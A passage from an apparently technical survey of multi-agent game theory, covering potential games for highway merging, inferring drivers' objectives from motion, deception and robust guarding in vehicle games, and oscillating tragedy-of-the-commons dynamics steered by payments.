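The collision counts for the two policies are practically identical, although Yan and Liu conclude that joint training is safer. Both policies crashed in about 3 per cent of runs among cars that held a constant speed and made no room. Among rule-based cars, the jointly trained car drove much more slowly and came slightly closer to others. The clear advantage of joint training is a smoother ride.

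A second test used recordings of traffic on the I-80 highway, with the software replacing a human driver in 100 merges.

| Driver | Collisions in 100 | Average closest distance (m) | Average speed (m/s) | Average jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0 | 9.5 | 7.9 | 2.63 |
| Single-agent policy | 3.6 | 10.5 | 6.8 | 4.07 |
| Jointly trained policy | 0 | 11.5 | 7.1 | 0.73 |

Here joint training does look safer than single-agent learning. It also looks smoother than the human drivers, though they were faster. But recorded cars cannot react to the software, so this test barely measures interaction, which was the reason for using a game. Neither test shows that the potential mattered. Showing that would require comparing the results with those of nine cars trained together on utilities that have no potential.

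### Adapting to other driving styles

A policy trained for one mix of drivers may suit another mix badly. Yan, Vamvoudakis and Liu (2026), in *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies*, look for a starting policy that a few learning steps can adapt to any of a range of games. If Φₘ is the potential of game m and θ contains the network's parameters, the training objective is

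maximise E[Φₘ(θ + η∇Φₘ(θ))].

The average is taken over the possible games, using the potential that the cars reach after a single gradient step. All the games use the same nine-car merge, but they differ in how strongly each surrounding car holds to its preferred speed, which serves as a measure of aggressiveness.

In three test games, the adapted policy needed no more than about ten gradient steps to match a policy trained specifically for that game. Yan and colleagues then tested 50 games from 100 starting positions each. The adapted policy had no collisions in 5,000 runs, compared with six for a policy that started from training on a different game. It also drove faster, at 12.2 metres per second against 11.5, but with more than five times the jerk. Six collisions are few, and they could all have come from one or two unusual games.

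Yan and colleagues also define a meta-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can raise its expected payoff after adaptation by changing only its own starting policy. They prove that the game of choosing starting policies has an exact potential if each agent's adaptation does not depend on the others' policies. The proof does not cover their algorithm, because its gradient step does depend on those policies. Each step also requires the potential of the new game, which includes the other drivers' preferences. A car on a real road would not have access to these preferences, although they are available in simulation.

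### Traffic assignment

Models of whole road networks have too many travellers to track individually. Liu and colleagues instead describe traffic by the flow xₜ(s, a), the share of travellers who are in state s at time t and choose action a. Their population version of a potential satisfies

∂Φ/∂xₜ(s, a) = δᵗQₜ(s, a, x),

where Q is the long-run value of choosing a in state s. Moving travellers from a worse option to a better one then raises Φ, and the points where no such move is left are equilibria.

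Two conditions guarantee this potential. Extra traffic on one option must affect a second option's payoff exactly as much as extra traffic on the second affects the first's payoff. Extra traffic must also have no average effect on where travellers go next. Liu and colleagues say the first condition often holds in transport, but the second generally does not. For example, when more taxis search the same district, each is less likely to find a passenger there, which changes where the taxis go next.

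If only the first condition holds, the same optimisation still gives an approximate equilibrium, in which any two options that travellers in the same state use differ in long-run value by at most ε. The bound doesn't cover options that nobody uses, so one of those could be much better.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on an artificial game with 200 states, 200 actions and 100 stages, not on a road network. Their gradient method brought the average gap between the options in use below 0.1% in two iterations, while the usual method of averaging successive best replies took 23. A third method, which moved straight to the best reply each time, never settled, like the two warehouse robots that kept switching aisles together. Its gap was still zero at every step, because each policy used only options that looked best at the time.

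### Games that nearly have a potential

Since exact potentials are rare, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Markov α-Potential Games*, measure how far a game is from having one. In a Markov α-potential game, whenever one agent changes its policy, the change in its long-run value and the change in Φ differ by at most α:

|ΔVᵢ − ΔΦ| ≤ α.

An exact potential game has α = 0. No policy change can raise Φ at its maximum, so no agent can gain more than α by changing its own policy. If an algorithm gets only within ε of the maximum, an agent can gain at most α + ε. *An α-Potential Game Approach to N-Player Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2026) states this bound for both open-loop and feedback policies.

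Guo and colleagues prove that every Markov game with finitely many states and actions has such a function for some α. *An α-potential game framework for N-player dynamic games* (2024) calls the relaxation essential, because many dynamic games without an exact potential have an approximate one. But Liu and colleagues point out that α can be arbitrarily large. In the matching-pennies example, each of the four moves around the cycle gains 2δ, while the function's changes must sum to zero, so α is at least 2δ. No agent can gain more than 2δ in that game, so the guarantee rules nothing out.

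The measure is more useful when agents nearly share a goal. Suppose every agent receives the team's payoff plus a private term between −κ and κ at each stage. If Φ is the team's long-run value, α is at most 2κ/(1 − δ). For κ = 0.01, that is 0.2 at δ = 0.9 and 2 at δ = 0.99. Small differences between the agents' interests add up over a long horizon, although total payoffs grow at the same rate. Guo and colleagues derive bounds for games of this type and for congestion games, and give an optimisation method that finds an upper bound on α for any Markov game. The racing planner α-RACER relied on the same idea.

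An engineer who controls the utilities can also change them so that the game has a potential. Lakheshar and Rezagholi (2026), in *A potentialization algorithm for games*, do this for single-stage games by giving all players one shared utility that never falls when a player makes a move that would have raised that player's original utility. They generated 1,000 random games with two players and ten actions each. Within the same time, simulated learning converged in 96.6 per cent of the altered games and 8.6 per cent of the originals. Average payoffs, measured by the original utilities, were 0.76 with the change and 0.79 without it.

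However, convergence can be of little use. In matching pennies, the algorithm sets every payoff to zero, which leaves nothing to learn, so learning stops immediately. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of players, and Lakheshar and Rezagholi leave Markov games to future work.

### How good the equilibria are

The price of anarchy has no general guarantee in Markov potential games, even if it is ideal in every state. Suppose two agents have the same utility, and each earns 1 per stage in the first state whatever they do. If both press a button in the same stage, they move permanently to a second state that gives each of them 100 per stage. Actions don't affect payoffs within either state, so every single-stage equilibrium is optimal and the price of anarchy is 1. In the multi-stage game, never pressing is an equilibrium because one agent cannot change the state alone.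 With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, never pressing is worth 10 to each agent, while both pressing at once is worth 901. The ratio is about 1 per cent, and a larger payoff in the second state would bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

Single-stage potential games have no general guarantee either. Coverage games have one because a sensor can always cover an unwatched area within its reach without help from the others. Similarly, a guarantee for a Markov game would require that agents be able to reach better states without acting together.

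Learning does not reliably avoid the poor equilibria. *Gradient play in stochastic games* proves that every strict equilibrium, where any deviation makes an agent worse off, is a local peak of the potential. If pressing the button slightly reduces an agent's reward, never pressing becomes a strict equilibrium, and agents that start close to it will stay there. Equilibria in which agents give every action some probability are less stable. Two identical warehouse robots that start with the same probabilities would drift together to the random equilibrium, but the slightest difference between them would grow until each had its own aisle.

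A central learner that chooses all the agents' actions jointly can find the best policy, but it has far more to learn. With nine cars and five possible accelerations each, separate learners have a total of 45 action probabilities to learn per state, while a central learner has about two million combinations of actions to consider.

Even the outcome that maximises the potential may not be the best one for the group. In Yan and Liu's design, a near-collision lowers the payoffs of both cars, but the potential includes this loss only once. Suppose each car loses 1, and the risky merge that causes the near-collision gains the merging car 1.5 in speed and comfort. The merge raises the potential by 0.5 but lowers the cars' total payoff by 0.5. Since Yan and Liu train all the cars centrally, they could maximise the total payoff instead, but the merging car would then gain by switching to the risky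 merge.

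## Merging traffic: objectives that must be inferred

A car merging onto a real highway has to infer the preferences of the drivers around it from how they move. One driver may be in a hurry, and another may be happy to leave a gap. These preferences are inherited utilities, unlike those in simulated training, which an engineer wrote as numbers.

Objectives can also be hidden in a single-stage game, as in a sealed-bid auction. In a game with several stages, agents can learn from one another's early behaviour what to expect later, and they can also act to change what others learn.

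### Inferring costs from motion

The racing planners started from known costs and computed an equilibrium. An inverse game starts from observed motion and looks for costs that would make that motion an equilibrium. Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester (2020), in *LUCIDGames*, narrow the search by writing each driver's cost as a weighted sum of features φ of the motion:

Jᵢ = θᵢ₁φᵢ₁ + θᵢ₂φᵢ₂ + …

A feature might be the squared difference from a desired speed, and its weight θ measures how much the driver cares about it. In their driving model, each driver has three unknown numbers: a desired speed, a desired lane and the weight γᵢ in a penalty for getting close to other cars,

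γᵢ Σ [max(0, D − dᵢⱼ)]².

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between cars i and j, and D is the distance at which closeness starts to matter. A driver with a low γᵢ is aggressive.

For example, suppose a highway driver would like to travel at 30 metres per second, but slowing to 20 would open a comfortable gap for the merging car. If the driver's cost is

θ₁(v − 30)² + θ₂(v − 20)²,

the best speed is (30θ₁ + 20θ₂)/(θ₁ + θ₂). A driver who settles at 28 must therefore care four times as much about speed as about the gap.

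Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora (2022), in *Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives*, solve an inverse game repeatedly while the car drives:

1. The car records the other cars' positions and headings, and keeps the last second of data.
2. It takes its current guess of every driver's desired speed and lane, solves the game that such drivers would play, and compares the resulting paths with the recorded ones.
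3. It calculates how the equilibrium would shift if the guess changed slightly, and corrects the guess in the direction that reduces the squared error. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the guess settles or it has made 30 corrections.
4. It solves the game for the next second with the corrected guess, carries out only the first input, and starts again a tenth of a second later.

The third step is possible because an equilibrium z satisfies a set of equations F(z, θ) = 0. Differentiating them gives

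∂z/∂θ = −(∂F/∂z)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ.

In the two-feature example, suppose the car already has the correct weights, 4 and 1, but starts with an estimated desired speed of 25. It predicts a speed of 24, which is 4 too low. Raising the estimate by 1 raises the prediction by 0.8, so the car keeps raising the estimate until it reaches 30.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated ramp, with 100 runs for each number of cars. One comparison planner also solved a game, but it assumed throughout that each driver wanted to keep their initial speed and lane. Another assumed that the other cars would keep their current velocity.

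| Planner | Collisions with 3 cars | Collisions with 5 cars | Collisions with 7 cars | Prediction error with 7 cars | Time per plan with 7 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game, objectives inferred | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.9 m | 0.68 s |
| Game, fixed guess | 0 | 5 | 8 | 8.2 m | 0.03 s |
| Constant velocity | 28 | 44 | 43 | 3.1 m | 0.03 s |

The merging car's own cost was not significantly higher with inferred objectives than with the true ones. The fixed guess predicted other cars' paths much less accurately than constant velocity did, yet it led to far fewer collisions. The inference was slow. With seven cars, each plan took almost 0.7 seconds, when only 0.1 seconds were available, and only the three-car version ran in real time. Using a neural network for the initial guess cut the computing time by more than 60 per cent.

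The planner of Le Cleac'h and colleagues instead keeps a probability distribution over the unknown numbers. It solves a game for each of several samples from the distribution, then shifts the distribution towards the samples whose solutions best predicted the next positions. In simulated merging, overtaking and obstacle avoidance, its prediction error started at around 4 metres and fell within about a second to close to that of a planner that knew the true objectives. A planner that kept the initial, wrong estimates still had about ten times the error at the end.

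In both sets of traffic experiments, the simulated drivers solved games with costs of the assumed form. The results therefore show that the methods can recover such costs, but not that human drivers have them.

### Why the data may not settle the answer

Multiplying all of a driver's weights by ten does not change the driver's best choice, so motion can reveal only the ratios between weights. The unknown scale does not affect predictions of that driver's behavior, but it matters if a designer wants to add up different drivers' costs to judge the traffic as a whole.

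Ratios can be ambiguous too. The driver travelling at 28 metres per second might have a desired speed of 28 and put no weight on the gap, a desired speed of 30 and put a quarter as much weight on the gap as on speed, or a desired speed of 32 and put half as much.

Günther, Handwerker and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise*, worked out the complete set of costs that fit an observed equilibrium in one class of games. In their example, two agents push a single number x towards zero. Agent 1's cost adds up Qx² + u₁² + Ru₂² over time, where u₁ and u₂ are the two agents' inputs, and the true values are Q = 2 and R = 0.5. At the observed equilibrium, u₂ is always −1.208x, so u₂² is always 1.46x². The data therefore cannot separate a dislike of large x from a dislike of the other agent's effort. Any non-negative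 R fits if Q is positive and

Q + 1.46R = 2.73.

Günther and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of weights for each agent from the possible solutions, excluding the true weights. All one million combinations reproduced the observed behaviour.

These costs can lead to different behavior when the situation changes. For example, if agent 2 stops acting, agent 1's best policy is u₁ = −2.70x when Q = 2.73 and R = 0, but u₁ = −2.36x when Q = 1.27 and R = 1. A merging car faces this problem because it is about to create a situation that the other drivers have not yet responded to. More data of the same kind would not show which cost is correct. *Offline and Online Nonlinear Inverse Differential Games* (Karg, Varga and Hohmann, 2024) guarantees only that its online method converges to some member of the set of equivalent costs, not necessarily the true one.

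Small changes to the vehicles do less harm. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (Ren and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that the loss from using inferred costs on slightly different vehicles grows in proportion to the errors in the costs and the vehicle model. In a simulation of three vehicles at an intersection, this held for errors up to about 0.075, but at 0.1 the vehicles no longer followed the original crossing paths. The proven bound also grows exponentially with the square of the number of steps, so the guarantee weakens over long periods.

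Ren and Kamgarpour also point out that a sharp turn may reflect either where a driver wants to go or a need to avoid a collision. Liu and colleagues' experiments included an older method that confuses the two because it leaves hard limits, such as the minimum distance between cars, out of the inference. With seven cars, its estimates of the drivers' objectives had about four times the error, and it had seven collisions instead of one.

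Some objectives can be inferred only late in an interaction. When cars are far apart, the closeness penalty is zero for any value of γᵢ, so nobody can estimate how aggressive a driver is. Le Cleac'h and colleagues argue that this matters little, since aggressiveness affects the predictions only when cars are close, but a merging car may have to choose a gap before then.

Even the correct costs may not determine what the drivers will do. Two drivers who both want to avoid a collision can have one equilibrium in which the first goes ahead and another in which the second does, just as either warehouse robot could have the wide aisle. *Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control* (Zhang, Han and Grammatico, 2023) presents a planner that prepares the merging car for several kinds of equilibrium. In some, the drivers choose as equals, and in others, called Stackelberg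 equilibria, one leads and the other responds. The paper validates the planner on real traffic data.

Drivers may not be playing an equilibrium. According to the survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a lane-changing model based on quantal response describes merging more realistically. In this model, drivers choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes, much as sensors do under log-linear learning. If we assume exact best replies when inferring objectives, we have to attribute every mistake to the driver's preferences. We might infer, for example, that a distracted driver who fails to slow down is aggressive.

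### Acting to learn and acting to mislead

The merging car can get more informative evidence by changing its own behaviour. Suppose it speeds up, so that the highway driver would need to slow only to 24 metres per second to open a gap. The three possible drivers, who all travelled at 28 before, would now choose 28, 28.8 and 29.3.

Such a test can raise the car's expected utility. Suppose half of all drivers yield and half close the gap. Merging has a utility of 10 if the driver yields and −30 if the driver closes the gap and forces the car to brake hard. Merging at once therefore has an average utility of −10, so a myopic car waits and gets 0. If the car first drifts towards the lane line, which lowers its utility by 1, a yielding driver eases off and the other kind speeds up. The car then merges only in front of drivers who yield, so its average utility is 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4, and the benefit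 of drifting comes entirely from the later stage.

To plan such tests, the car has to treat its own beliefs as part of the state. If b(θ) is the probability it gives to objective θ, then after taking action a and observing y, it updates this to

b′(θ) = b(θ) P(y | θ, a) / Σ b(θ′) P(y | θ′, a),

where the sum runs over all possible objectives θ′. The action appears in the formula, so each move affects what the car will know later. Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues (2023), in *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction*, describe games that model this exactly as generally intractable.

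The other driver may also understand that the merging car is drifting to test whether they will yield. Suppose a driver who would yield loses 2 if the car merges in front, but only 1 by briefly speeding up. If the merging car takes speeding up as a refusal, this driver gains by pretending to be one who won't yield. Once all yielding drivers do this, the merging car learns nothing by drifting and should not do it.

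Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Dynamic Games of Asymmetric Information for Deceptive Autonomous Vehicles*, study such behaviour in a multi-stage game. Each robot has a private type, such as its goal, and the others update their beliefs about it from what they observe. In equilibrium, each robot acts optimally given its beliefs, and those beliefs are consistent with how the robots act. In *Desensitization and Deception in Differential Games with Asymmetric Information* (2023), a better-informed evader maximises a weighted sum of its original payoff and a payoff for misleading its pursuer. Even an agent with no opponent may want to hide its goal. Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, model how observers predict an agent's destination. They then compute routes that mislead the observers and evaluate the results in user studies.

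Le Cleac'h and colleagues assume that the other drivers already know everyone's true objectives, so the robot doesn't have to, in their words, "estimate the estimates" of the others. Their method still worked when the simulated drivers had noisy estimates, but none of those drivers was trying to mislead the robot.

### Plans that branch

Contingency planning prepares for several objectives without requiring the car to test for them. Peters and colleagues illustrate it with a pedestrian in the middle of the road who may continue or turn back. The car plans one path for each possibility, with the restriction that all the paths begin the same way:

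minimise Σ b(θ) J(z_θ), with identical inputs in every path z_θ before time t_b.

The branching time t_b is when the car expects to know the pedestrian's intention. If t_b is the first step, the car has no shared plan and must pick a path immediately. If it picks the most likely one and the guess is wrong, it can end up on a collision course. If t_b is the end of the plan, one path must be safe in every case, so the car brakes hard. A branching time in between lets the car slow a little and keep both paths available.

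Suppose a merging car should end up 10 metres ahead of its current course if a driver yields and 10 metres behind it otherwise. The car can adjust its position in two steps, and the driver's intention becomes clear after the first. The penalty for each step is the square of the adjustment in metres. If the probability of yielding is 0.8, the best first adjustment is 3 metres forward, with an expected total penalty of 82. Planning as if the driver were certain to yield gives a first adjustment of 5 metres and an expected penalty of 90, while staying on course during the first step gives a penalty of 100.

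Peters and colleagues keep the computation manageable by assuming that the uncertainty disappears at t_b whatever the car does. The planner therefore accounts for future learning but assigns no value to drifting towards the lane line to learn sooner. It also needs a list of possible objectives that includes the true one.

With several other drivers, a plan with one branching time is too crude, because the drivers' intentions become clear at different moments. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) lets the plan branch once for each driver. In 100 simulated interactions among three agents, this raised the success rate from 66 to 94 per cent. The number of combinations of intentions still multiplies with each driver, so the method solves a separate game for each combination in parallel and gradually brings the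 shared parts of the paths into agreement. This cut average computing time from 1.72 to 0.46 seconds per step.

A car that only avoids collisions might keep giving way until it misses its exit. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (Schweppe and Schmuck, 2025) adds a higher level of planning that guarantees progress towards a long-term goal, under stated assumptions about how other agents behave. Contingency games then handle the interactions along the way.

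### Guarding against deviations

In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control* (Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar, 2026), each agent starts from the policies it expects the others to follow and guards against limited deviations from them, instead of trying to infer objectives.

Their motivating example has two agents and the state

x(t + 1) = 1.05x(t) + u₁(t) + u₂(t).

Each agent's objective penalizes its own effort and the state's final distance from zero. At the Nash equilibrium, each agent leaves much of the work to the other, and for most of the game the state shrinks by only about 2% per step. If either agent does slightly less than expected, the state can grow instead.

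A guarded agent imagines an adversary that controls the other agents' inputs but pays for departing from what they would really do. Agent i's cost becomes

Jᵢ = max over d of [cost to i if the others play d − mᵢ Σ ‖d(t) − u₋ᵢ(t)‖²],

where u₋ᵢ(t) is what the others are expected to do. As mᵢ grows without limit for every agent, deviations become too expensive for the adversaries, and the result is the ordinary Nash equilibrium. As mᵢ falls to zero, the expected policies stop mattering and agent i prepares for the worst, as in a standard form of robust control called H∞ control. This second limit requires an extra charge sᵢ Σ ‖d(t)‖² on the adversary's inputs, because otherwise it could do unlimited damage. With both charges, the adversary's inputs are cheapest at a fraction mᵢ/(sᵢ + mᵢ) of the expected ones.

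In the motivating example, setting m₁ = 1.2 and leaving agent 2 unguarded multiplies the state by about 0.464 at each step. After ten steps, less than a thousandth of the initial state remains, compared with 82 per cent at the Nash equilibrium.

A one-stage version shows what guarding does. Let the state start at 1, let the agents add u and v, and let each agent's cost be the square of its own input plus the square of the final state y = 1 + u + v. The first agent's adversary does best by shifting v by y/(m − 1), which turns that agent's cost into

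u² + [m/(m − 1)] y².

Guarding against the adversary is therefore the same as putting more weight on the final state. If m is 1 or less, the adversary can make the cost arbitrarily large.

| m for both agents | Each agent's input | Final state | Each agent's actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (Nash) | −0.333 | 0.333 | 0.222 |
| 2 | −0.400 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1.25 | −0.455 | 0.091 | 0.215 |
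| Approaching 1 | −0.500 | 0.000 | 0.250 |

At m = 2, both agents do better than at the Nash equilibrium, and here they happen to reach the joint optimum. Caution offsets each agent's tendency to leave work to the other. Velasevic and colleagues call such gains a "free lunch", but in this example the gain disappears if the agents become too cautious.

Their platooning experiment has four vehicles in one lane, with a desired gap of 20 metres. When the gaps start at 5 metres, followers with strong protection (m = 160) end up with gaps of more than 20 metres, and the extra distance increases towards the back. Followers with weak protection (m = 1,000) approach 20 metres from below. When the gaps start at 20 metres, the level of protection makes no difference because the safety penalty never applies.

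In the inventory experiment, four firms build up capacity over ten periods. Each guards against the others flooding the market, so all of them invest less. In one version, the firms share a fixed prize of 30 in proportion to their capacity, and each firm's return rises from 3.7 at m = 0.4 to 5.5 at m = 0.05. Because the firms are identical, each gets 7.5 of the prize at either level, and returns rise because each firm spends about 2.0 instead of 3.8. In the other version, the price falls as total capacity rises, and returns peak at 53.0 with m = 2, compared with 46.3 at m = 5 and 48.5 at m = 1. Customers are worse off because they get less supply at a higher price, much as they do when pricing algorithms keep prices high.

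The network experiment has one central agent linked to four others, each trying to bring its state from 0 to 5 in 20 steps. Only the central agent protects itself, and two of its neighbours follow harmful policies in half the tests.

| Centre's policy | Neighbours | Centre's final state | Centre's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded | As expected | 4.09 | 2.45 |
| Guarded | As expected | 4.76 | 4.51 |
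| Unguarded | Two harmful | 2.22 | 19.70 |
| Guarded | Two harmful | 4.21 | 9.18 |

The guarded policy nearly doubles the centre's cost when nothing goes wrong and halves it when two neighbours misbehave. On these figures, it lowers the average cost if such misbehaviour occurs more than about 16 per cent of the time. However, the test favours the guarded policy because the neighbours misbehave in exactly the way it was designed to handle.

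Protection can also remove the ambiguity between equilibria. Velasevic and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique under certain conditions, which strong enough protection can help satisfy. The platooning and inventory experiments do not meet these conditions, but the algorithm still converged in those experiments.

### What each approach needs to know

Inferring the drivers' objectives requires a model of how the vehicles move, a list of features that describes those objectives reasonably well, and time to watch the drivers. The drivers must also behave roughly as the assumed equilibrium predicts. Inference is most dangerous when it produces a wrong objective with high confidence. The merging car may have predicted a driver perfectly for several seconds using an objective that gives the wrong prediction as soon as the car moves into the gap.

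Agents that guard against deviations still need to know each other's objectives. Velasevic and colleagues compute the expected policies from every agent's cost and from how strongly each agent guards itself. A merging car would therefore have to know or guess the other drivers' aims and levels of caution, but the method reduces the harm from small errors in these guesses.

The engineer must also choose m. If m is too high, the car has little protection; if it is too low, the car becomes overly cautious or the problem has no solution. The penalty measures only the size of a deviation, not the reason for it. A driver who unexpectedly heads for an exit may deviate far more than the car has prepared for, but a car that prepares for such large deviations will leave all other drivers more room than they need. Because m is fixed, the car is as cautious after following a predictable driver for ten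 minutes as it was at the start.

This makes protection most useful in the first moments of an encounter, before inference has any data. When their car's estimates are uncertain, Le Cleac'h and colleagues enlarge the zone it must avoid. If a human driver might cut in to pass an obstacle, the car first slows down, then speeds up as the driver's intention becomes clear and the zone shrinks. But the zone covers only the paths that the assumed costs can produce. A designer could use inferred costs to set the expected policies and keep a finite m to protect against behaviour those costs do not explain.

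## A shared resource: payoffs and preferences that change

A merging car can use what it has inferred about a driver because the driver's aims stay much the same during the merge. In other systems, the agents' actions change the payoffs themselves. *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* gives the example of a fishery, where the payoff from heavy fishing depends on the number of fish, which depends in turn on how many boats fish heavily.

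*An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback* (Weitz, Eksin and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple model of this feedback. A tragedy of the commons occurs when agents who each pursue their own payoff ruin a resource they all need. In the model, the resource can recover and be ruined again, repeatedly.

### Payoffs that depend on the resource

A large population shares a resource whose level n runs from 0 (depleted) to 1 (full). Agents meet in pairs, and each either cooperates, which restores the resource, or defects, which depletes it. The table shows an agent's payoff in the symmetric version of the model.

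| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 5 − 2n | 1 − n |
| **Agent defects** | 3 + 2n | n |

When the resource is full, the game is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, and defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other agent does. When the resource is depleted, the two rows of the payoff matrix swap, so cooperating always gives a higher payoff.

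If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator's average payoff exceeds a defector's by

(2 − 4n)x + (1 − 2n)(1 − x) = (1 − 2n)(1 + x).

Cooperation therefore pays when n is below 1/2 and fails when n is above it. Two equations describe how the population and the resource change together:

ε dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 + x)(1 − 2n)

dn/dt = n(1 − n)[θx − (1 − x)].

The first is the replicator equation, a learning rule from evolutionary biology under which an action spreads in proportion to its payoff advantage. When ε is small, behaviour changes faster than the resource. In the second equation, θ is the rate at which cooperators restore the resource relative to the rate at which defectors deplete it. With θ = 2, the resource grows whenever more than a third of the agents cooperate.

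When the resource is depleted and nearly everyone defects, cooperation pays, so it spreads and the resource recovers. Once n passes 1/2, defection pays and spreads, but the resource keeps growing until fewer than a third of the agents cooperate. Then the resource declines, and the cycle starts again. Weitz and colleagues prove that the system follows a closed loop forever unless it starts at the balance point (x = 1/3 and n = 1/2 when θ = 2) or at an extreme value of x or n.

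The size of the loop depends on the starting point. With θ = 2, the quantity

n(1 − n) [x(1 − x)/(1 + x)²]^ε

never changes, which makes the extremes easy to calculate. If ε = 0.1 and the system starts with half the agents cooperating and n = 0.4, the share of cooperators swings between about 10 and 69 per cent, and n swings between 0.39 and 0.61. If it starts with 90 per cent cooperating and n = 0.01, the resource goes from less than 1 per cent to more than 99 per cent and back. Over a full cycle, x averages 1/3 and n averages 1/2 in both cases, so the averages conceal the difference between a mild fluctuation and a near-collapse.

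Neither fixed payoff table predicts this. A modeller who measured the payoffs when the resource was full would predict that everyone ends up defecting, and one who measured them when it was depleted would predict that everyone ends up cooperating. Both would correctly predict the direction in which behaviour was about to move, but not where it would end. Averaging the two tables doesn't help, because cooperating and defecting then have the same payoff.

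### When the cycles die out

The symmetric version has an odd feature for a model of a fishery, which is that mutual cooperation pays 5 when the resource is depleted and only 3 when it is full. Weitz and colleagues also study payoffs without this symmetry, such as these:

| | Depleted, other cooperates | Depleted, other defects | Full, other cooperates | Full, other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
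| **Agent cooperates** | 3.5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| **Agent defects** | 2 | 0.05 | 7 | 2 |

Let a and b be the gains from cooperating in the depleted state, against a cooperator and a defector respectively, and let c and d be the corresponding gains from defecting in the full state. If d/c is greater than b/a, the cycles grow, and the system spends longer and longer near each extreme before moving to the next. If d/c is smaller, the cycles die out. In the symmetric version both ratios are 1/2, so the cycles neither grow nor shrink. In this table, b/a is 0.95/1.5, or 0.63, and d/c is 1/3, so the cycles die out.

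Weitz and colleagues describe this outcome as averting the tragedy, but the agents still earn far less than they could. With θ = 2, the system settles with a third of the agents cooperating and the resource at 40 per cent, and each agent earns about 1.9. If everyone cooperated, the resource would fill up and each would earn 4.

If cooperating among defectors in the depleted state has a lower payoff than defecting, the resource collapses for good, even if cooperators do well among other cooperators. The speed of the feedback matters less, since changing ε from 0.1 to 10 altered the path but not whether the cycles died out.

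Lin and Weitz (2019), in *Spatial Interactions and Oscillatory Tragedies of the Commons*, also found the cycles in random simulations of individual agents, so the cycles do not require treating the population as a continuous quantity. Their exact form depends on the learning rule. The replicator equation assumes that agents imitate one another at a rate proportional to the difference in payoffs. *General non-linear imitation leads to limit cycles in eco-evolutionary dynamics* (2022) shows that other forms of imitation can produce limit cycles, which attract the system from other starting points.

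### Steering with payments

A controller can change where such a system goes by adding to the payoffs. Suppose that a regulator pays cooperators an extra 0.8 in the symmetric version, so that their advantage becomes

(1 − 2n)(1 + x) + 0.8.

With θ = 2, the balance point moves to n = 0.8, and the loops become spirals into it. However, the long-run share of cooperators stays at 1/3 despite the payment, because that is the only share at which the resource neither grows nor shrinks. The regulator has to keep paying to maintain the fuller, stable resource.

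This calculation assumes that the regulator knows how agents respond to payoffs. Canyakmaz, Sakos and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes*, consider a planner who knows the original payoffs but not the agents' learning rule. The planner can add a payment ω to the payoffs and can see the agents' current strategies x, which change according to

dx/dt = f(x, ω).

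The planner has to estimate f, so it makes small random payments, records how the strategies change, and fits a polynomial to a handful of observations. Many polynomials would fit so few observations, so the method accepts only those that keep probabilities valid and have agents shift towards strategies that raise their own expected payoff, given what the others are doing. The planner then uses model predictive control to bring the agents close to a target at low cost, replanning after each payment, as the racing cars did after each input.

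One test is the stag hunt, in which two hunters get 4 each if both hunt the stag, a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 1, and a hunter who goes after a rabbit always gets 3. Hunting the stag is worthwhile only if the other hunter is more than two-thirds likely to join in. In the paper's main example, the hunters start with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 of hunting the stag, so without payments they would drift towards hunting rabbits. The planner can add up to 2 to a payoff, which is enough to make the stag the better choice if there is any chance that the other hunter will join in. After four observations, the planner steered both hunters to the stag. Once both probabilities exceed two-thirds, the payments can stop, because the hunters will keep hunting the stag without them.

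The other tests are harder because the agents' learning does not settle at the target on its own. In matching pennies, the aim was to get both players to choose heads and tails with equal probability, but the simulated learning rule circles around that point. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with chaotic learning, the planner reached the equilibrium after 11 observations even though it could adjust only some of the payoffs. To keep the agents at these targets, a planner would have to keep correcting any disturbance.

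The table compares the method with two alternatives, with results averaged over 100 starting points. One alternative is a neural network trained with a penalty for violating the two conditions, and the other is a regression that does not include them. The error is the final distance of each player's probability from the target.

| Game | Model of the agents | Final error | Control cost |
|---|---|---|---|
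| Stag hunt | Constrained polynomial | 0.0002 | 50 |
| Stag hunt | Neural network | 0.66 | 1,090 |
| Stag hunt | Unconstrained regression | 0.78 | 1,270 |
| Matching pennies | Constrained polynomial | 0.10 | 226 |
| Matching pennies | Neural network | 0.20 | 269 |
| Matching pennies | Unconstrained regression | 0.28 | 3 billion |

The method nearly solves the stag hunt. In matching pennies it does better than the alternatives, but an average error of 0.10 against a target of 0.5 means that many runs ended well away from the equilibrium. This comparison also used 50 observations instead of six.

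All the simulated agents were myopic, as the second condition requires. A hunter who understood that the payments would stop once both hunted the stag might keep hunting rabbits to prolong the payments. The planner's model would then be wrong, and the planner could not find out why from more data on myopic behaviour.

### Learning while payoffs drift

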